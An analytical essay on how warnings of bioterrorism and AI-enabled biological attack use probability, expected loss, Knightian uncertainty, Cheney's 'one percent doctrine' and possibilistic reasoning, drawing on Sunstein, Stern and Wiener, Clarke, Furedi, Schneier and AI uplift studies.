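# Worst-Case and Possibility-Based Reasoning in Warnings of Bioterrorism and AI-Enabled Biological Attack

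## Biological catastrophe, probability and expected loss

Catastrophic bioterrorism is a mass-casualty attack in which people not acting for a state deliberately release a pathogen or toxin. No such attack has happened, but by the late 1990s US agencies were spending billions of dollars to prepare for chemical and biological terrorism, and the spread of capable AI systems has since brought the subject to a new audience. Some people who warn of a biological attack estimate its likelihood and base their recommendations on that estimate. Others hold that the outcome would be so bad that its likelihood hardly matters. This view is best known from the "one percent doctrine" of 2001, under which US officials were to treat a 1 percent chance of some catastrophes as a certainty.

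"Mass casualties" has no settled meaning. In 1999 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) found that no federal agency had a working definition. According to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), the health department planned around 1,000 casualties, including injuries, and admitted that the number was arbitrary. Later studies often set the threshold at 100,000 deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reserves "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill around 100 million. Evidence that an attack with 1,000 casualties is likely provides very little information about the likelihood of one that kills 100 million.

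### Past attacks and the arrival of AI

Few biological attacks have been recorded. *Bioterrorism*, a study of the Global Terrorism Database, counts 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, which caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries and made up 0.02 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks. Most of the injuries probably came from one incident in 1984, when the Rajneeshee, a religious cult in Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to keep people from voting in a local election. In that attack, 751 people fell ill and none died. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 gave 11 people the inhaled form of the disease and killed five of them, according to *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (Danzig, 2003). The *Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, which counts more broadly, lists 123 events with biological agents between 1990 and 2020.

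AI has revived the concern because it might supply the skill that most would-be attackers lack. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than without one. Uplift can mean helping someone write a plausible plan or helping them carry it out with their own hands. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, was designed to measure the hands-on kind, on the grounds that laboratory skill is one of the main barriers that stop novices from making biological weapons.

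The evidence is mixed. In the largest public randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But those models are now well behind the best ones, and news in autumn 2026 suggested greater risk. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cited recent novel viruses made with AI as a reason to build layered defenses immediately. The AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, thought this disclosure fed the debate over slowing AI down. In October Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could "change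 the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported the warning alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish.

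### Expected loss

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an event is. It means little unless the event and time period are specified. Consequence is the harm that follows if the event happens. "Risk" properly covers both. *Combating Terrorism* (Hinton, 1999), General Accounting Office testimony to the Senate, defines it as the likelihood that a threat will do harm, with some severity of consequences.

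Expected loss puts the two together. Multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products:

expected loss = (probability 1 × harm 1) + (probability 2 × harm 2) + …

Take an invented city. Suppose the chance of a major release there is 1 in 10,000 in any year, and that a release would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100,000 × 1/10,000, or 10 deaths a year. No actual year looks like that, of course. In almost every year nobody dies, once in a very long while 100,000 people do, and 10 is the average. (Someone who thinks 100,000 deaths at once are worse than 100,000 separate ones can enter a larger number for the harm. The multiplication stays the same.)

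The average is useful because the city can compare it with the cost of preparedness. A program that costs $20 million a year and halves the deaths would prevent 5 expected deaths a year, at $4 million each. If the city is willing to pay up to $10 million to prevent a death on its roads, the program is worth funding as long as it prevents at least 2 expected deaths a year. Since the program would prevent 50,000 deaths in a release, it breaks even if the probability of a release is 2 in 50,000, or 1 in 25,000, a year.

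The invented city has about a 99.5 percent chance of going fifty years without a release, yet its expected loss over that period is 500 deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that real terrorism and war follow this pattern, with rare, enormous events accounting for most of the expected deaths. If they are right, nine deaths in half a century is weak evidence that the expected loss is small.

### When nobody can supply the probability

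The city's 1 in 10,000 figure had no source. Real planners need a basis for such a number, and in 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that for some dangers they have none. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this problem to regulation in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under risk, in economists' narrow sense, they can do both. When people cannot even list the outcomes, Sunstein calls the situation ignorance.

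Bounded uncertainty, Sunstein's term for a case between risk and full Knightian uncertainty, matters a good deal for biological attacks. In this case, people know that a probability falls within some range, say above 1 percent and below 5 percent, but know nothing about where. A very narrow range is almost as informative as a single probability, while a range from 1 percent to 99 percent is almost "pure" uncertainty.

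A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. Suppose the city's experts agree only that the annual chance of a release is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000. The program breaks even at 1 in 25,000, so it is worth its cost anywhere in that range, and the experts don't need a more precise estimate. If their range is instead 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, it includes the break-even point, and the calculation can't show whether the program is worth its cost. The city then needs either better information or a different decision rule, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

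Some economists deny that pure uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal the odds they would accept. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because a probability inferred from someone's choices isn't necessarily worth acting on. But Sunstein also concedes that pure uncertainty is pretty rare in regulation, and that regulators can usually place the probability within a manageable range.

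The historical record of bioterrorism seems to give a better upper bound than lower bound on the annual probability of a mass-fatality attack. If the chance of such an attack somewhere in the world had been 6 percent in every year since 1970, the chance of going fifty years without one would have been about 1 in 20, so a steady rate much above 6 percent is hard to believe. The record provides no lower bound, because it fits a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million about equally well. People who worry about AI don't think the rate is steady, which makes the upper bound less reliable too.

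It is hard to claim pure uncertainty consistently. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009) that no sound calculation could show whether anyone would effectively use biological weapons within the next decade, year or month. He added the fair warning that uncertainty about timing is not the same as improbability. Yet he ended the passage by judging it "more likely than not" that a taste for bioterrorism would arrive, which is a probability above one half with no deadline.

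### Possible, likely, terrible, justified

Arguments about biological attack slide easily between four statements:

1. An attack of this kind is possible.
2. It is likely.
3. It would be terrible.
4. It justifies this particular measure.

Possibility is the easiest of these to establish. It requires only a path with no step that nature or present technology rules out. GAO set out the usual path: obtain a virulent culture, grow it, process it into a form that spreads, improvise a device, and disseminate the agent. If someone could complete all of these steps, an attack is possible, even if nobody has ever tried one. Dolnik, looking back on 2001, correctly observed that the absence of a mass-fatality attack so far does not preclude one tomorrow, though the same remark would have been correct on any day of the past fifty years.

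The probability that a feasible attack happens within a stated period depends on whether someone wants to carry it out, has or can acquire the skill, and completes every step without getting caught. These chances multiply, so an attacker with an even chance at each of five steps completes all five about 3 times in 100. An AI system that provides uplift on one step makes the whole attack more likely, but the size of the increase depends on the chances of success at the other steps. On motive, Danzig thought most terrorist groups would keep to explosives because they are risk-averse and imitative, but he noted that imitation could lead them to biological weapons after one conspicuous success with them.

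The claim that an attack would be terrible rests on separate evidence about doses, dispersal, weather and medical care. Estimates can vary widely with the assumptions. According to a calculation in Danzig's 2003 paper, a gram of anthrax spores could in theory kill 100,000 unprotected people if it were spread with perfect efficiency in ideal weather. Danzig's planning figure for a gram released in a city was 100 to 1,000 people exposed to a lethal dose. Readers of a warning that quotes only the theoretical figure may well mistake the worst case for the expected one.

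To justify a measure, a planner also needs to know what it costs, how much harm it would prevent, and what else the money could do. Hinton told senators that the United States "cannot fund all the possibilities that have dire consequences". Even someone certain that an attack is coming has no reason to buy a vaccine that doesn't work. Some measures also add to the danger. In *Bioweapons*, a 2005 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Alan Pearson warned that research on new biological threats, done in the name of defense, could stimulate the threats it was meant to counter.

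### The probability test

One question helps to show which of these statements an argument actually leans on. Would its recommendation change if the probability were ten times smaller? Call this the probability test, and try it on two invented warnings to the city:

> "The chance of a major release here is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is high enough to make the $20 million program worth its cost."

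> "Nobody can rule out a release that kills 100,000 people here, so the city must fund the $20 million program."

Only the warning that gives odds passes. At 1 in 100,000, the program would prevent half an expected death a year, at a cost of $40 million per death, and the city should spend its money elsewhere. The warning that nobody can rule out a release still supports the program just as strongly, because a release is no easier to rule out at 1 in 100,000, or even at 1 in 10 million, than at 1 in 10,000.

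Passing means little by itself, because a warning with a made-up number passes as easily as one with a careful estimate. The 1 in 10,000 might be a guess, but critics can now dispute it.

Failing this test doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong, either. The city might be right to fund the program even if the argument for it is bad. The measure may be cheap. If the program cost $100,000 a year, it would break even at an attack probability of 1 in 5 million, so a tenfold cut from 1 in 10,000 would not change the conclusion. Such an argument still has a probability below which its conclusion reverses, and whoever makes the argument can calculate it. The measure may also be useful without any attack, as Danzig expected of mass-vaccination plans for smallpox, which would help against other contagious diseases too. Or the uncertainty may be pure, in which case there is no probability to make ten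 times smaller. Sunstein thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the chance of a true catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, though the case for them weakens as the benefits they sacrifice grow.

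## The one percent doctrine

A warning can include a probability that its conclusion does not depend on. The best-known example comes from a briefing in the White House Situation Room in November 2001. CIA director George Tenet told Vice President Dick Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks.

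The journalist Ron Suskind described the scene in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview with the same title. In his account, Cheney said that even if there was only a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Cheney added, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

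The source for the quotation is Suskind's book. In another interview, Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind said that more than a hundred people across the government had cooperated with him, but he declined to discuss who they were. There is better evidence for the campfire meeting. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, then the CIA's top counterterrorism expert on weapons of mass destruction, spoke about it on the record in The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*. He said that Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a centrifuge expert from Pakistan's weapons program, had sat with bin Laden "describing how to build a nuclear bomb".

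Cheney's remark was about a nuclear bomb, but Suskind broadened the doctrine in retelling it. His summary in the book covers any 1 percent chance of "the unimaginable coming true". On Democracy Now!, he described Cheney as talking about a 1 percent chance that terrorists had weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes biological weapons. Anyone who applies the doctrine to bioterrorism relies on one of these broader versions.

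### Three readings

Cheney's words allow at least three readings, and they lead to quite different policies.

On the certainty reading, officials respond as they would if they knew the threat was real. The rule applies only to their actions, so Cheney could still think the chance was 1 percent.

On the evidence reading, officials may act before anyone has shown that the threat is probably real. In civil courts, the "preponderance of evidence" standard means "more likely than not", so Cheney was refusing to wait for a probability above one half. This reading covers when officials may act, but not how forcefully.

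On the expected-loss reading, Cheney was only saying that a small chance of an enormous harm is a large expected loss and deserves a proportionate response, which most economists would agree with.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. A measure would remove the threat completely, but its total burden, including money and casualties, is equivalent to 5,000 lives. Officials who follow the certainty reading compare 5,000 with 100,000 and adopt the measure. Officials who use expected loss compare 5,000 with 1,000 and look for a less burdensome one. The measure would break even if the probability of an attack were 5 percent. The evidence reading lets officials act without proof, but it gives them no reason to choose this particular measure.

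One could defend the measure by giving extra weight to deaths that happen all at once, a "catastrophe premium" that Stern and Wiener (2006) accept in *Precaution Against Terrorism*. For the measure to break even, the premium would have to make the deaths count five times as much. The certainty reading leads officials to overstate less likely threats more, because it works like a premium that multiplies the weight of the deaths by 100 for a threat with a 1 percent chance, by 10 for a threat with a 10 percent chance, and by 1 for a certain threat.

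Cheney's words best fit the certainty reading, since he used the word "certainty" about the response. His dismissal of "a preponderance of evidence" fits the evidence reading. The expected-loss reading is the most charitable and has the least support. Its main support is that Cheney, according to Suskind in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event" during the same briefing. But a planner comparing expected losses would spend at most a hundredth as much on a 1 percent chance as on a certainty, and Cheney asked for the same response to both.

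Suskind's own explanation of the doctrine is closer to the evidence reading. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, he said that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. The certainty and evidence readings are compatible, because officials could require very little evidence before acting and then respond with full force to any threat that met that standard.

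On the certainty reading, a tenfold drop in probability from 50 percent to 5 percent would not change the recommended response, but a drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take the threat below the threshold, where the doctrine prescribes no response. A planner who took the figure literally would therefore treat a 1.1 percent chance as a certainty and perhaps do nothing about a 0.9 percent chance. Probably nobody meant it that literally. Writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron paraphrased the threshold as "the smallest significant chance", which avoids the odd cutoff but leaves officials to decide what counts as significant.

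### Did it drive policy?

Suskind told Democracy Now! that the doctrine shaped events in Afghanistan, Iraq and the wider war on terror, and that it let the United States operate in an "evidence-free realm". Critics usually cite Iraq, and some of the public record fits. President Bush argued in 2002 that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which matches the evidence reading almost word for word. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later complained that the Bush administration had treated "unaccounted for" weapons as existing ones, which is closer to the certainty reading.

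But Iraq is weaker evidence for the doctrine's influence than it looks. Suskind himself said that the administration discussed overthrowing Saddam Hussein at its first National Security Council meeting, in January 2001, ten months before Cheney's remark. He also said that officials wanted to make an example of Saddam to deter other countries from challenging the United States. And Waldron pointed out that very few people who sincerely thought Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1 percent. They might have said one in three, or one in five. With chances that high, someone could make an ordinary expected-loss argument for war, and the dispute would mostly be about what the war would cost.

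### A hundred threats at 1 percent

Intelligence agencies hear about many plots at once. Suppose they have a hundred independent reports, each with a 1 percent chance of being true. On average one of the plots is real, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is. Officials who treat every report as a certainty must respond in full to all hundred. If each response does harm equivalent to 5,000 deaths and each real plot would kill 100,000 people, they do harm equivalent to 500,000 deaths to prevent an expected 100,000.

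The doctrine also doesn't help officials decide which threat to deal with first. If two plots would each kill 100,000 people, and one has a 2 percent chance of being real and the other a 40 percent chance, a sensible official with only one team would send it after the more likely plot. An official who treats both as certain has no reason to prefer either. Waldron's example is from 2003, when American authorities suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of landmarks in the pixels of electronic photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times that year and the public alert level kept rising, but the theory turned out to have little basis.

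Waldron also worried about measures that people accept only in extreme cases. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a ticking nuclear bomb is. Under Cheney's rule, a small chance that the bomb exists and that the prisoner knows about it would be enough to permit torture.

The response may also carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that expects an invasion might use its weapons while it still has them, or give them to terrorists. If there is a 1 percent chance of that, officials who follow the doctrine must treat disaster as certain whether they invade or do nothing. They can escape this dilemma by applying the rule only to the enemy's plans, but they need a reason to do so, and Cheney's remark doesn't include one.

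### Target risks and countervailing risks

Stern and Wiener work out this problem in detail. Their subject was the US National Security Strategy of September 2002, which called for "anticipatory action" against enemies even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. They saw it as the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental policy, applied to terrorism. In their terms, the danger that a measure is meant to reduce is the target risk, and the dangers that it creates or makes worse are countervailing risks. A measure may also bring ancillary benefits, as when better emergency planning for an attack helps in a natural epidemic. It is worth taking if

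reduction in target risk + ancillary benefits > costs + increase in countervailing risks

Stern and Wiener take unlikely threats seriously. In their illustration, a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people is an expected loss of 5,000 lives a year, which could justify extensive countermeasures. They concede that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified the invasion, if leaders had good reason to expect a cheap war with few side effects. But they object that nobody seems to have carefully examined the war's likely costs and side effects.

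By mid-2005 the United States had directly spent more than $150 billion on the war. One count put civilian deaths at about 24,000, and a household survey published in *The Lancet* had already estimated 100,000 or more. The invasion may also have helped terrorists recruit, and it gave other countries a reason to doubt the next American warning.

The countervailing risk most relevant to the doctrine is that war could spread the weapons it was meant to eliminate. After the invasion, Iraqi authorities reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed and had warned the United States to guard. Stern and Wiener note that this danger would have been greater if Iraq had actually possessed the weapons. So an official who treated the weapons as a certainty should have worried more about both invading and not invading.

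They also argue that the public debate focused on the wrong question, which was whether the weapons were real, as if the answer would settle what to do. Whether a response is justified depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes, so a real threat doesn't justify every response, and an uncertain threat can justify some. This seems to me the most damaging point against the certainty reading, because it applies even when the threat is certain.

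Their conclusion about Iraq is less reliable than their method. They acknowledge that they wrote partly with hindsight and used only public information, and they could not say whether the war had raised or lowered the risk of an attack with weapons of mass destruction.

### The case for acting early

The best defense of Cheney is that intelligence arrives late and the harm from waiting is sometimes irreversible. He heard about the campfire meeting about three months after it took place. Stern and Wiener cite a list of eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons program turned out to be more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. If a plot advances while analysts are still arguing about it, officials who wait for a preponderance of evidence may not get it until the attack happens.

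Stern and Wiener agree that acting early against a growing threat can be better than waiting, even though the uncertainty is greater. But they add that the same reasoning would allow attacks on countries that have no weapons, based on guesses about their plans. Past underestimates can also lead analysts to overestimate later threats, as seems to have happened with Iraq.

The strength of the defense depends on how much harm the response would do. In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths, suppose that a month of investigation would show for certain whether the plot is real, and that a real plot has a 1 in 10 chance of striking during that month. Waiting would then lead to 0.01 × 0.1 × 100,000, or 100 expected deaths from an attack. Officials would use the measure that causes 5,000 deaths only if the plot was real and had not yet struck, which adds another 45 expected deaths.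 The total is 145, compared with 5,000 for acting at once. But if the measure would cause only 50 deaths, acting at once would be the better choice.

The defense of the doctrine works well for cheap steps, such as tracing the scientists and guarding nuclear material, but badly for wars, which are expensive and hard to undo. Stern and Wiener also point out that the American and British governments spent months on diplomacy before invading Iraq, so they had time for a proper analysis.

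### Smallpox in 2002

The evidence that officials applied the doctrine to biological threats is thin. The nearest case is smallpox, which some officials feared Iraq possessed. A Cato Institute commentary written before the Iraq war repeated a report that Cheney was pressing for mass vaccination. In HuffPost's *Germ Warfare*, a hostile account of Cheney's circle, a health official named Hauer recalled "a lot of pressure" from the vice president's office. Neither report shows that Cheney was using a 1 percent rule, since someone who thought an attack fairly likely would have pressed for the same thing. Cheney did later describe an attack as likely. After he left office, he spoke of a "high probability" of a nuclear or biological attack, according to Truthdig's *Cheney Claims ‘High Probability’ of WMD Attack*.

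The policy the administration chose looks more like a compromise. When Bush announced it in December 2002, he said the government had no information that a release was imminent, but that it was prudent to prepare for the possibility. The plan covered about a million military and health care workers, followed by up to 10 million emergency workers. The Washington Post opinion article *Unprepared for Smallpox* criticized the plan as too cautious, given intelligence agencies' "high confidence" that Saddam had the virus.

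On the certainty reading, the government should have vaccinated everyone. The vaccine had historically killed one or two people per million, so the Hoover Institution estimated that vaccinating the whole population would cause 300 to 600 deaths, far fewer than a certain attack that would kill 100,000 people. Even at a 1 percent chance of such an attack, mass vaccination would reduce expected deaths if the vaccine prevented all deaths from the attack. Ignoring financial costs, the break-even probability would be between 0.3 and 0.6 percent. The administration's choice of a smaller program suggests either that it thought an attack was less likely than that, or that it expected to be able to vaccinate most people after a release.

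## Arguing from what is possible

People who argue from possibility move from "this could happen" or "nobody can exclude this" straight to "we must act", without estimating how likely the event is. The earlier warning that nobody could rule out a release in the invented city is an example. This reasoning lacks the probability cutoff that even the one percent doctrine has, under which good evidence that an attack is very unlikely could in principle justify not acting.

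Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The outcome is conceivable.
2. Nobody can exclude it.
3. Nobody can know how likely it is.
4. So we must act as if it will happen.

Few people state all four lines together. More often, a speaker states one or two and leaves the audience to fill in the rest, which makes the weak steps easy to miss.

### Testing the steps

The first premise is weak because it is true of nearly everything. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), a paper on nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied what he calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so nobody should do A. Hansson points out that people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action, or the failure to take it, could start a social conflict that ends in a war.

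The second premise sets a standard of proof that nobody can meet. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that it begs the question to assume that people must prove a nightmare impossible before they may act. Some AI companies now say that they "cannot rule out" dangerous abilities in their models, but they tie the phrase to particular safeguards. A related slogan is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it in February 2002 when asked for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

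The slogan holds only if a search would probably have found nothing even if there were something to find. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a group has a hidden laboratory, and that a search would find an existing laboratory 80 percent of the time. If they search and find nothing, they still can't rule out a laboratory, but the chance that there is one falls to about 2 percent.

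The third premise is harder to dismiss. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), argues that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution that approximates a normal curve. One reply is that analysts can use a different curve. Legal Planet's *Extreme Events* (2010) describes "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme events are more likely than under a normal curve. If the tallest man in the world is about eight feet tall, the next record holder under a normal curve might be 8'2" but not sixteen feet, whereas under a fat-tailed curve a new record can be far beyond the old one. That answers Clarke's point about the shape of the curve, but analysts still need data to estimate how fat the tail is, and fifty years of recorded bioterrorism, with nine deaths, don't provide much.

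Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, points out that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so an analyst has to list every outcome or put the unlisted ones into a leftover category. Nobody knows what probability to give that category, and analysts tend to make it too small. Derbyshire prefers a measure devised by the economist G. L. S. Shackle, based on how surprising each outcome would be. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so analysts can add new scenarios without changing their ratings of the old ones.

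This is a good reason to distrust a table of risks that looks complete. It is less useful to someone warning of a particular attack, because that person has already listed the scenario. Planners can often at least set an upper limit on its probability, even when they can't give a single figure.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. Acting as if an attack will happen means treating its probability as 1, and someone who has no idea how likely it is has no more reason to choose 1 than 0. The response may also have terrible outcomes. Schneier gives the example of the 2010 volcanic ash cloud from Iceland, when planes might have crashed if they flew, but grounding them might have made organs arrive too late for transplants.

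Hansson turned this point into two tests. In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite outcome that is at least as plausible and at least as important. Research on a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker, but it could also help someone develop a vaccine. If nobody can say which is more plausible, one can't decide the matter from the possibility of an attack alone. In the test of alternative causes, one checks whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the suspected cause. An AI model could help someone plan an attack, but if a textbook would help just as much, this is no argument against the model in particular. Uplift studies measure how much more a model helps than existing sources such as textbooks.

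### Three senses of "possible"

In late 2008 a commission of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked readers to imagine a terrorist who buys genes and uses them to make an existing pathogen more virulent. Whether that is possible depends on what "possible" means.

Such an attack is logically possible because its description contains no contradiction. This is a very weak standard, since it is also logically possible for a terrorist to make a pathogen that infects only left-handed people.

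An attack is technically feasible if someone with the best existing staff and equipment could carry it out. Biologists can investigate whether that is the case, and the answer may differ between pathogens.

An attack is feasible for a real actor if a particular person or group could carry it out with the skill, money and time they have, without getting caught. The relevant evidence is about what people can do. The Rajneeshees contaminated salad bars, but that is little evidence of whether they could have altered a pathogen. The trial with 153 novices also addressed this kind of feasibility. AI uplift matters most here, though AI that designs new viruses may also extend what the best laboratories can do.

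Warnings go wrong when a speaker gives evidence for one sense of "possible" and draws a conclusion that needs another. For example, a success in a well-funded state laboratory shows that something is technically feasible, but an audience may conclude that a small cult could do it next year. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposes in *What's the worst case?* that people who describe an uncertain future should distinguish between types of possibility. An attack may also be unlikely even when real actors could carry it out, as with contaminating a salad bar, which a great many people could do but almost none will.

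### Clarke's defense

Clarke served on a National Academy of Sciences committee that studied how to reopen public buildings after a biological attack. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he defends a kind of thinking that "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". He does not defend the whole four-line argument. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that possibilistic thinking should balance probabilistic thinking, and in his 2008 paper he adds that possibilistic thinking doesn't ignore likelihood.

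Clarke's best example, from *Worst Case Disasters of the Past*, is a train fire in a Baltimore tunnel in July 2001. The train carried dangerous materials but no nuclear waste, and Clarke asked what would have happened if it had. US rules required nuclear waste containers to withstand 1,475 degrees Fahrenheit for thirty minutes. By even the most conservative estimates, the fire burned at 1,500 degrees for twenty-four hours. So the rule didn't cover a fire that had actually happened, and Clarke could find that out without knowing how often trains burn in tunnels. A container still might not have leaked, since its makers may have left a margin.

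An average can hide this kind of weakness. In the invented city, biological releases would cause an average of 10 deaths a year, but a hospital plan for 10 deaths would be useless in an attack that could kill 100,000. Planners have to imagine that attack in detail to discover, for example, that the hospitals all rely on the same supplier.

Clarke also tries to make imagining disasters more rigorous by asking what would have prevented past ones. The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife, which killed 583 people, happened only because maybe a dozen things went wrong, and it would have been avoided if any one of them had gone right. A planner can likewise list the steps an imagined attack requires and look for one that is easy to block.

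His everyday examples are less convincing. Airline passengers, he says, know that a crash is very unlikely and also what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. But they board because a crash is unlikely, and most would stay at home if one flight in a hundred crashed. He also compares worst-case thinking to life insurance, but insurers set prices by the probability of death.

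Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a mixed case for arguing from what is possible. Clarke calls it "predictable and predicted", so officials didn't need a special way of thinking about the improbable to foresee it. They apparently found it easier to imagine the disaster than to prepare for it. According to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, an exercise the year before had simulated a storm surge over the city's levees and the evacuation of more than a million people, and a regional emergency director praised the progress made.

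### Two critics

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), treats Clarke's book as a symptom of a wider change. He argues that Western institutions increasingly ask what can possibly go wrong instead of what is likely to, and confuse the two. In his view, officials who treat their ignorance as grounds for action give little weight to evidence and make terrorists seem more powerful than they are.

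Rumsfeld's answer about Iraq fits Furedi's thesis well, but some of Furedi's other terrorism examples are weaker. He criticizes a British parliamentary committee that, after the London bombings of July 2005, approved of the security service's plan to get into "the unknowns" and look for plots it hadn't detected. Finding unknown plots is surely what a security service is for. One of his opening examples is an expert panel's 2008 warning to the US Congress that a biological attack was likely by 2013. That warning may have had other faults, but it wasn't possibilistic, because it gave both a likelihood and a deadline.

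His longest example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000 because their programs would read the year as 1900. A Pentagon consultant said that, in the worst case, "we could not rule out" a social collapse like Rwanda's or Bosnia's. Lloyd's of London refused to insure ships without a certificate that their systems were ready. Organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and some of the loudest warnings came from companies that sold repairs.

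Furedi blames the expense on precautionary thinking, but he doesn't consider how many failures the repairs prevented. New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked. Telling which would require comparing organizations that made many repairs with similar ones that made few. The Y2K bug is also an odd example of an unknowable threat, although some experts at the time called it one. Engineers knew the fault and the date, and could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke, so people who predicted social collapse could have partly checked whether it was likely, but they didn't.

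In a shorter and more practical essay, Schneier defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. Besides the burden of proof, he raises three objections: it counts only one side of the costs and benefits, it can support any position or its opposite, and it "validates ignorance" by focusing on what people don't know. The first problem largely explains the second, since people on each side of a debate can choose a worst case that supports their position.

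A reader commented on the essay that a made-up probability distribution is worse than admitted ignorance, citing the formulas banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis. The warning about false precision is fair, but admitting ignorance doesn't help anyone decide which worst-case scenario to act on.

### Where they disagree

Schneier and Furedi aren't independent critics, since Schneier quotes Furedi with approval. Schneier's definition doesn't describe Clarke, who wants planners to consider likelihood as well. All three could probably accept the comparison between the Baltimore fire and the container rule.

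Clarke, Furedi and Schneier disagree about which mistake institutions usually make. Clarke thinks officials hide behind low probabilities and make "outrageous claims" about what they can control, while Furedi and Schneier think officials exaggerate remote dangers and spend accordingly. Both sides have real cases, but none of the three has counted how often each mistake occurs. As Furedi notes, Clarke's claim that risks "look safe" when people think in probabilities is too strong. Thinking in probabilities gives the city 500 expected deaths over fifty years, which doesn't look safe.

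They also disagree about what frightening scenarios do to people. Furedi and Schneier think such scenarios make people feel powerless. Clarke says more than five decades of disaster research have found panic to be very rare, and he would give more resources to neighbors, teachers and other people who will be at the scene. Clarke has the better evidence about behavior during a disaster, but Furedi is mainly worried about the effect of years of warnings beforehand, which research on panic doesn't settle.

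Schneier and Clarke disagree less about the burden of proof than they first appear to. Schneier puts it on whoever proposes a change, while Clarke puts it on officials who claim to have a danger under control. If a city wants to open a laboratory for dangerous pathogens, the city bears the burden under both rules. The rules conflict when someone proposes a new security measure and officials reply that the existing ones are good enough.

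### When possibility is enough

Hansson gives a case in which a mere possibility should determine what someone does. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Do not pull the trigger. You never know, it can be loaded." The visitor should listen, even though he has no particular reason to think the pistol is loaded.

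The advice is good because he loses nothing by stopping and the harm would be death. It also helps to know that people do load pistols, since nobody would heed the same warning about an object that was very unlikely to fire.

The mere possibility of a biological attack can justify three kinds of action. The first is investigating the threat, if that is cheap and safe, because the result may be an estimate of how likely an attack is. The second is testing a plan against an extreme case, as Clarke did with the container rule. The third is taking a precaution that costs almost nothing, such as keeping an up-to-date list of whom to call after a suspicious outbreak. However, small costs add up. A large city can easily afford one $10,000 precaution, but 10,000 of them, one for each imaginable disaster, would cost $100 million.

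### Choosing among possible disasters

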